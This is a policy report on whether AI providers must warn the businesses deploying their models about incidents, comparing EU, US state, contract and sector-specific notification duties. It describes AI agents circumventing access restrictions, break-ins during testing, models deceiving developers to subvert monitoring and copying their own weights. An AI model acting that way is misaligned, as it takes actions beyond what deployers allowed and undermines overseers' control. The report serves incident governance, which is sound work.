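# Incident notification duties from AI model providers to the businesses that deploy their models

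## What notification is and which incidents it would cover

An incident notification duty legally requires a company that supplies an AI model to tell the businesses using it when the model has misbehaved. Many countries similarly require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected. Governments' rules on AI incidents so far mostly concern reports to public authorities, and it is much less clear what a supplier owes the firms that run its model inside their own products.

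A provider is a company that develops a model and supplies it to others. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the provider's model in its own product or work. A person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. An intermediary, such as a cloud platform that resells access to the model, may stand between the provider and the deployer. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to identify the companies behind the AI incidents in public databases.

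The Act's terms are slightly more specific. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a chain in which a bank builds an application on another company's model and a human resources department uses the application to help decide on job applicants. Under the Act, the bank is a "downstream provider" and only the department is a deployer. For the purposes of notification, both count as deployers because both depend on the model's developer for information about the model. The paper locates the information gaps along the chain in that dependence.

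### An example: the coding agent

Suppose a provider sells a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software over many steps without supervision. Some weeks after release, its engineers notice that when a restriction blocks the agent from using a file or command, the agent sometimes finds another way to get the same result. It may read a protected file through a program that the restriction does not cover. Three thousand businesses use the agent, and they have given it different access rights. A two-person web studio lets it edit a folder of drafts, while a payments firm lets it change the software that moves money. A hospital group bought access through a cloud platform and is not on the provider's customer list.

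The example is invented but plausible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models worked around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

### Who sees what

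The provider sees more than any one customer does because it runs tests that customers can't, uses the agent in its own offices, and receives complaints from many customers. With forty similar complaints, it can recognize a pattern in what the web studio would take for a glitch. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026), a researcher at OpenAI, used reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening, and then to assess whether the assistant had done something to cause it. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models, and some of the faults appeared to be imperceptible to the users themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported another search that only a provider could make, of roughly 481 million of its own transcripts, for cases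 like four break-ins its models had committed during testing.

Providers cannot see every incident. Sheahan's method covers only conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so it misses businesses that withhold that permission. Intermediaries limit what providers can see even more. AWS's *Data retention*, a documentation page for the cloud platform Amazon Bedrock, explains that for some models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, but does not share them with the model's provider. For many other models, customers can choose to have the platform store nothing. So if the hospital group's agent gets around a block, the provider may learn of it only if the hospital group or the platform reports it.

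A deployer sees much less of a model's use than the provider does, but it knows its own part in more detail. It knows which files the agent was supposed to leave alone and which records have gone missing. A provider reading the same transcript may see only a command that succeeded, with no way to tell that the deployer had forbidden it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law can interrupt AI agents, similarly points out that deployers' records may reveal failures that the provider's evaluations did not anticipate. EU law already requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider first of a serious incident. The notification discussed here would instead go from the provider to deployers.

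*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm. It cites *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The share for Microsoft's other cloud services was 13.7%. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the generative AI services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from ordinary cloud software.

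This figure is limited evidence about misbehaving models. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so the figure does not measure how often a customer knew first. Most of the incidents were also reliability faults. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved a model that ran normally but returned bad output. Yet this last group is the closest to misbehaviour, and Chen and colleagues single it out as often identified by users. A monitor that watches for failed requests will catch an outage but not an agent that bypasses a permission, because the monitor registers every request as successful.

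### Notification, reporting, sharing and response

A notification is a message that a provider sends to deployers about an incident so that they can act on it. It is easy to confuse with other ways of sharing news about incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The brief distinguishes the activities in its title by timing, direction and purpose. The table below condenses the Forum's scheme and adds notification as a last row.

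| Activity | Who tells whom | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Continuously, usually ahead of any particular event | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | Industry tells a public authority | After an event that meets set criteria | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | Depends on the case; the affected developer leads | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Containment and repair |
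| Notification | A provider tells its deployers | After an event that meets set criteria | Protective action by deployers |

In the Forum's scheme, reporting runs from industry to authorities, and there is no separate category for a provider's warning to its business customers. The closest is incident response, where the Forum lists "affected parties" among the actors but does not settle what anyone must tell them. None of the Forum's categories would reliably serve as notification in the example. An official who reads a report about the coding agent cannot withdraw its access to the payments firm's servers, but the firm can do so in minutes. Information sharing would not help the firm much either. The Forum's own sharing agreement, signed by its members in March 2025, began as a pilot among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

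Notification also differs from incident reporting in its aim. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that a reporting system usually serves either learning or accountability. Few systems serve both because the two aims call for opposite designs, since a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Notification is meant to let someone protect themselves in time, which requires less precise information than accountability does. The payments firm could act on a notice that "the agent may be bypassing file permissions, and the cause is unknown," even though the same notice would be thin evidence for a penalty.

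### Alignment-relevant incidents and their neighbours

An alignment-relevant incident is an event showing that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer and deployer did not intend, such as deceiving them or working around a restriction. The coding agent's detours are a clear case. Other events can do as much damage to a customer without revealing anything of this kind about the model:

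- In a data breach, an intruder copies customers' source code from the provider's servers. The model has played no part.
- In an outage, the agent is unreachable for an afternoon and work stops.
- In a case of misuse by a user, an employee of the web studio tells the agent to copy a competitor's files, and it does what it was told.
- In an ordinary error, the agent confuses two date formats and writes a program that sends invoices a month late.

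Ordinary errors are the hardest category to separate from alignment-relevant incidents. Sheahan describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and received one that deleted entire rows, with no backup and no question beforehand. She counts this as misalignment, though a minor violation of OpenAI's rules. Under the definition used here, it looks more like an error, because the model misjudged what the user wanted but didn't evade anyone's instructions. The same reasoning would not apply to a model that kept making destructive guesses after users had told it to ask first. An incident can also fall into more than one category. If the coding agent bypasses a permission and sends patient records to an outside server, the hospital group has suffered both a data breach and an alignment-relevant incident.

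A provider also cannot always tell at first which kind of event it is dealing with. Chen and colleagues note that an unexpected output may come from faulty hardware, misconfiguration, a code defect or misuse; worn-out processors can make a model produce gibberish. Even a provider with full access to the evidence can change its mind. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, then some weeks later found misalignment in them. A duty that applied only after the provider had settled the cause would therefore take effect late, and perhaps never.

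An event of any kind may or may not cause harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harmful events as incidents, and distinguish both from hazards, the underlying conditions that make an incident possible. In the example, the agent's tendency to look for detours is a hazard. If it gets past a block at the payments firm but changes nothing important, that is a near miss, and if it corrupts a day's transactions, that is a harmful event. Official and private definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, also accepts near harm.

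The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, arguing that broad mandatory triggers make important reports harder to notice and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to send the notices, but the argument has some force where one authority receives reports from an entire industry. It has less force for notification, because a deployer would hear only about the models it runs, and a near miss at one customer may be the only warning another customer gets before real damage. Volume could still be a problem, particularly for a business that runs a dozen models from several providers.

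Any notification rule must also set a trigger, a threshold and a clock. The trigger is the kind of event that creates the duty, for example "the model circumvented an access restriction". The threshold is how severe, likely or relevant the event must be before notice is due. A rule might require notice only to customers whose agent can touch live systems, which would cover the payments firm but not the web studio. The clock is the time allowed for notice and the moment that time starts to run. The starting moment can matter more than the number of hours, because a 72-hour deadline counted from the first credible complaint may fall weeks before one counted from a confirmed diagnosis.

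Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model causes across separate deployments. For notification, it seems most sensible to treat the discovery of the behaviour as the incident. The provider would then send one notice to up to 3,000 businesses. If each occurrence counted separately, the payments firm might receive a new notice every time the agent misbehaved at another company.

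### What a deployer can do with a notice

The provider can do much of the repair. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests that providers facing a security incident may need to return to a known-safe version of the model, revoke access or restrict what agents can do. Deployers may need to contain compromised connections, disable affected applications or coordinate with the provider. Even if the provider can correct the coding agent for everybody within the hour, it still needs to tell deployers, because the correction at best prevents future harm. It does nothing about what the agent did in the weeks before, and a provider that has only just found a problem may have no correction to offer.

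A deployer's quickest response is to withdraw the agent's permissions. The payments firm can cut the agent off from its live systems the same afternoon, without understanding why the model behaves as it does. It can also switch to an earlier version of the model if it knows which versions have the fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident records give the exact model and system version, and that developers and deployers log the changes in each new version. If a notice omitted the version, deployers would not know whether it applied to them.

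Searching past logs is the step where the deployer is hardest to replace, because only the deployer knows what it had forbidden the agent to do. It can look for each time a permission stopped the agent and check what the agent did next. But a customer that chose zero retention on Amazon Bedrock and kept no records of its own has no logs to search. The deployer can also warn its own customers, such as the merchants whose payments the agent's code handled, and they may need to make their own checks.

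Some evidence suggests that customers' own actions matter in practice. In the severe incidents at Microsoft, 10.0% of the fixes came from outside, including from partners and customers, and engineers sometimes advised customers to change their prompts or move to a stable model. Most of these incidents were, again, reliability faults. The share of outside fixes could well be higher for an agent whose ability to do harm depends on the permissions each customer grants, but nobody appears to have measured it.

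Recipient mitigation is the reduction in harm that comes from what the notified party does. Notice could also reduce harm by deterrence, which means that firms take more care because they would have to disclose incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues point to American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those filings were public. A notice to 3,000 businesses would reach a narrower audience, but those businesses pay the provider and can take their money elsewhere. Companies seem to disclose little without a specific duty. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with securities filings and found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them. Filings are written for investors, however, so companies may have told their customers about incidents that they left out of the filings.

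A notification duty can achieve mitigation or deterrence without the other. If no reasonable test would have caught the coding agent's detours, a notice could still save the payments firm's records, but having to send it would have given the provider little reason to test differently. Conversely, a provider that wants to avoid telling 3,000 customers about a careless release may test more thoroughly, even if most of them would never have opened the notice.

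## What AI law and contracts require providers to tell deployers

Most AI incident duties require providers to inform a public authority, or deployers to inform the provider. Few require providers to inform deployers. Of those few, the ones in force in December 2026 concern documentation or personal data breaches, and the European duty that comes closest to requiring a warning about a faulty system will not apply before December 2027.

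The term "notification" is slightly ambiguous, because lawyers use it for messages to authorities as well as to deployers. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, for example, covers the Act's procedure for reporting serious incidents to a regulator.

### Reports to authorities under the AI Act

That procedure is in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. These are systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, education and emergency triage, and systems built into certain regulated products. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

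Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, the system's provider must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or amounts to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report first.

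The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the provider and the authority both use all their time, the first official step comes 22 days after the provider discovers the incident, and that step need not include notifying anyone else who runs the system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an "early warning system", but the warning is for authorities, so that they can identify harmful patterns. The Commission was due to issue final guidance by August 2025. It opened a consultation on the draft that September and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, had still not published a final version in the summer of 2026.

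It is not entirely clear whether Article 73 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties of those who make and use them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in another chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore still gives a start date of 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. Read literally, the regulation supports the earlier date. In practice the central bank is probably right, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, and without them a provider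 has no high-risk system to report on.

### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems owe each other

Once the postponed rules apply, deployers will have to give providers faster and more specific information than they get in return. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system in line with the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

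Suppose twenty hospitals use the same AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. At one hospital, the system starts overriding the nurses' corrections, and a patient waits too long and dies. The hospital must tell the provider at once, and the provider must report to the authority within ten days. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires the provider to tell the other nineteen hospitals.

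Article 20 partly fills this gap. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform distributors "and, where applicable, the deployers". This duty is in one respect broader than Article 73's, because it is triggered by non-compliance, even without harm. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output. A triage system that undoes nurses' corrections arguably fails that requirement even if no patient is harmed, so Article 20 could cover a near miss that Article 73 would not.

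Article 20 has weaknesses, though. The provider first judges whether its own system complies, and a provider that regards the overrides as occasional errors in a compliant system would see no reason to tell anyone. The article also ties the notice to the corrective action and doesn't specify what the notice must contain. "We have updated the system" might be enough, with no mention of the affected versions or dates.

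Many systems will also be exempt from Article 20 for some time. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design remains unchanged. A triage system launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, since providers replace models often.

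### Information along the supply chain

Under Article 25, a business that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the legal role of provider. A recruitment agency would do this if it turned a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. Under the Omnibus amendments, the original provider must give such a business the necessary information, technical access and, where relevant, details of "known limitations and failure modes". That phrase is the closest the Act comes to requiring a supplier to tell a customer how its product goes wrong.

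The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider of a general assistant could presumably say so in its terms of use and owe the agency nothing under this paragraph. The paragraph also does not expressly require updates after the first handover. One can reasonably argue that updates are due anyway, because the information must enable the new provider to meet its own obligations, which include monitoring the system for as long as it is in use.

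The same argument applies to Article 25(4), which may matter more in practice. The provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of its components must agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give, so that the provider can "fully comply" with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components. Full compliance includes investigating serious incidents, and a company that has built a triage tool on another firm's model can hardly do that without knowing about the model's faults. An agreement that doesn't require the supplier to disclose those faults would arguably fall short. The amended Act also allows fines for breaches of both paragraphs.

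Even so, each paragraph benefits a company that provides a high-risk system of its own. The hospital merely uses the triage tool, so for a warning about the model to reach it, the model's developer would have to notify the toolmaker under the agreement, and the toolmaker would then have to notify the hospital under Article 20. The Article 20 duty applies only if the toolmaker concludes that its own system no longer complies.

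Almost none of these requirements would apply to the coding agent from the earlier example. Writing software is not in itself one of the listed high-risk uses, so the payments firm would get no notice under Article 20, however much money the agent's code moves.

### General-purpose models

The rules on general-purpose AI models are the most relevant to the agent's provider. They have applied since August 2025, but providers of models placed on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

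Article 53 requires these providers to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to look for ways around restrictions is a limitation in the ordinary sense, so a provider that discovers this tendency in its model arguably has to revise the documentation. This is probably the closest duty now in force to a notification duty for model behaviour.

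The EU AI Act requires providers to make documentation available to businesses that build their models into systems, but this falls short of a duty to warn them about incidents. A customer that read the documentation in March has no reason to open it again in June. The Act's list of minimum contents covers matters such as the model's architecture, its licence and the formats it accepts, and does not mention incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance, adds that signatories should answer requests for further information within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances. But the customer has to ask, and it may not know there is an incident to ask about. A business that uses the agent as supplied, without building it into a system of its own, is not among the recipients of the documentation.

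Article 55 covers incidents, but it applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it as requiring providers of these models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a template for these reports, separate from its unfinished guidance on Article 73.

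Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory should send a first report within two days of learning that its model may have been involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

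Two details of the commitment are relevant to alignment. The cybersecurity category expressly includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model) out of its developer's control. Reports should also mention related patterns from monitoring, which may include near misses. Deployers appear in the commitment mainly as sources of incident reports. Signatories should make it easier for them to report incidents to the provider or the AI Office, but the commitment does not set out any notification to deployers.

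OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. Deployers might want the same answers, but the Act gives them no comparable power to demand them.

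The Act excludes AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows. A provider might find a fault in such a model and have good reason to suspect that the version its customers run has the same fault, yet the research incident could fall outside the reporting rules.

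### State laws in the United States

California was the first American state to require incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a "frontier model", meaning a general model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

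- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as that of a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion, and in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
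- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind is alignment-relevant almost by definition, and it is the only one that does not require harm. The coding agent incident would still probably not qualify, because the agent worked around restrictions set by customers and the law covers models that deceive their developer. Even if an agent hid its workarounds from the provider's own monitors, the incident would qualify only if it showed an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

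Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Deployers can use the same reporting channel, which is open to the public.

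SB 53 does not require providers to tell customers about incidents, and very little of what the Office learns would reach them indirectly. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention affected businesses. From January 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so the payments firm could not tell from it whether its own model was involved. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have.

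The law's transparency rules give deployers some information when they choose a model. A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. But a new report is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so discovering a fault in an existing model does not require one.

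Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and by March 2026 the amendment had brought it close to California's law, according to *The new frontier*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The main difference for incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. New York also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an office to oversee developers.

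Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). An audit might reveal that a provider handles incidents badly, but it would come too late to help a customer with a particular incident.

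KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the three laws could together become a de facto national standard, although federal challenges may undo some of them. Such a standard would not require notice to customers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage severe risks. A safety framework tells deployers how a developer plans to respond to incidents but does not notify them when one occurs.

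Congress has not required AI providers to notify deployers of incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals, none of them law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might encourage providers to warn their customers early, but it would not require them to.

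As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to tell the Attorney General and "all known deployers" about risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had 90 days to do this after discovering that their system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, or after receiving a credible report from a deployer. Legislators postponed the law before its original start date in February 2026, so it is more useful as a model for drafting than as protection for deployers.

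The Colorado text shows that a provider can send the same message to the authority and its customers, and that one deployer's report can trigger a warning to the others. But limiting notice to "known" deployers would leave out customers the provider cannot identify, such as the hospital group. Discrimination is also a narrow trigger that would miss an agent that bypasses file permissions for all customers alike.

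### What contracts promise

Where the law doesn't require providers to report an incident, a deployer could ask for notice in its contract. In the data processing terms they offer business customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already promise to report personal data breaches without undue delay, as EU data protection law requires of any company that processes personal data for a customer.

A breach of security triggers that notice if it leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. Some model misbehaviour would qualify. If an agent running on the provider's servers sent a hospital's patient records to a stranger, the provider would struggle to argue that the leak was exempt because a model caused it. But if the agent rewrote a payments firm's settlement code through a program it was allowed to use, the incident might not involve personal data. Discovering that the agent might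 do this at any of 3,000 customers would be even less likely to count as a breach.

Large customers can negotiate for more, and public bodies can use the EU's model contractual clauses for buying high-risk AI. These optional clauses require a supplier to take corrective action and inform the buyer if it has reason to think that the system does not conform to the contract. They closely follow Article 20 of the Act and share its main weakness, which is that the supplier must first conclude that something is wrong with its product. However, a buyer can put the clauses in a contract now, without waiting for the Act's duty to apply in December 2027.

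A two-person web studio has no such bargaining power and accepts the provider's standard terms. The hospital group's contract is with the cloud platform, so even if the provider promised its direct customers generous notice of incidents, the hospital group wouldn't benefit unless the platform had agreed to pass notices on.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum share information under an agreement that covers vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities of concern. A provider's competitors could therefore learn of a new way to defeat its model's safeguards before its customers do.

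There may be good reasons for that order. A competitor can check whether its own model has the same flaw, and a message to six companies is less likely to leak to attackers than a message to thousands. Those reasons are weaker for a fault like the coding agent's, which can cause harm without an attacker and which the customer can contain by withdrawing permissions. The agreement leaves out non-member developers and deployers as a class. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are partial exceptions, since they develop their own models and also resell other companies' models on their cloud platforms. They may learn of a problem as Forum members while their cloud customers are still running the affected model, and the agreement was not designed to pass the warning on to those customers.

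### The duties compared

The table lists the main duties by sender and recipient. The first column gives dates for duties that did not yet apply in December 2026.

| Duty | Sender | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
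| AI Act, Article 26(5) (from December 2027) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authorities | Serious incident | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | System does not comply with the Act | Corrective action immediately; no separate limit for the notice |
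| AI Act, Article 25(2) (from December 2027) | Original provider of a system | Business that turns it into a high-risk system | The change to high-risk use | None stated |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies building the model into their own systems | None; standing documentation | Keep up to date; 14 days to answer requests under the Code |
| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
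| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | State authority | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 (postponed) | Developer of a high-risk system | Attorney General and known deployers | Actual or likely algorithmic discrimination | 90 days |
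| Data processing terms | Provider handling a customer's personal data | That customer | Personal data breach | Without undue delay |

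## How other laws make suppliers warn their business customers

Several laws outside AI already require suppliers to warn businesses that depend on them. The closest ones cover personal data, health records, banking services and products that contain software. American product liability law also imposes a general duty to warn customers about dangers a seller discovers after the sale. Lawmakers had leaks, outages and defective goods in mind, so few of these duties would clearly cover the coding agent from the earlier example. They are more useful as models for drafting. They differ most on whether the supplier or the customer decides that an incident matters.

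### Personal data and health records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital stores patient records with a cloud company, the hospital is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, gives each of them a duty to report breaches.

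Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor must notify the controller of any personal data breach, however minor, "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The law sets no limit in hours for this notice. A processor that fails to give it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has confirmed in its guidelines that the processor need not assess that risk before notifying the controller.

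This arrangement makes sense because a processor often doesn't know what it is storing. The cloud company can see that a stranger copied a file with 40,000 rows, but only the hospital knows whether those rows contain HIV test results or canteen orders.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, has a similar rule for a "business associate", a company that handles patient information for a hospital, doctor or insurer. eCFR's *Notification by a business associate* (2009) requires the company to notify that customer of a breach of "unsecured" health information, which roughly means unencrypted information. The threshold is low, because HIPAA's regulations presume that improper access is a breach unless the business associate demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. It must give notice "without unreasonable delay" and at most 60 days after discovering the breach. The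 Department of Health and Human Services can fine the business associate directly, and the fine rises with culpability.

HIPAA is stricter than the GDPR about what a supplier ought to know. A business associate "discovers" a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Any employee's knowledge counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. Under such a rule, an AI provider with forty similar complaints in its support queue could not claim ignorance on the grounds that nobody had compared them. The business associate must also identify the affected patients as far as possible and pass on further details as they become available, so it has no reason to delay the notice until it has all the facts.

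Sixty days would be far too long for an agent with access to live payments. After a leak, the hospital can only limit the consequences, but an agent that gets around restrictions can do new damage every day until someone withdraws its permissions.

### Banking

Since May 2022, companies that perform certain services for American banks, such as bookkeeping and payment processing, have had to warn those banks about serious disruption. The rule's official text is *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (Federal Register, 2021).

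A service provider must notify its bank customer of a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted or degraded the service for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to. A computer-security incident is an event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The three federal agencies behind the rule count software failures and staff errors as well as attacks. The provider must give notice "as soon as possible" after determining that an incident meets this threshold, and the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) notes that the rule sets no specific time limit. The notice must reach at least one contact the bank has designated, according to the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021), a memo from one of the agencies. The rule sets no penalty of its own, so the agencies would have to enforce it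 through their general powers over banks' suppliers.

The agencies had first proposed a broader rule that would have made service providers notify two people at each affected bank "immediately" about any incident they believed in good faith could disrupt services for four hours. Most of the 35 comments supported the proposal in general, but many commenters wanted it narrower. The agencies agreed that "good faith" was too subjective and replaced it with the service provider's own determination. They also required that the disruption be material.

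Under the final rule, each bank, rather than its service provider, assesses how serious the incident is for that bank. The agencies recognised that the provider may not be able to. If the bank decides the incident is serious enough, it has 36 hours to tell its regulator. It can do so by phone, and the agencies generally do not expect to act against a bank that reports by mistake.

Most commenters wanted suppliers to notify only affected banks, because they feared that notifying everyone would lead to harmful over-reporting. One disagreed, arguing that a disruption may prove broader than it first appears. The majority is probably right about outages, since a supplier can usually tell whose service has failed. Deciding who is "affected" is harder when 3,000 customers run a model with the same fault and only a few have seen it.

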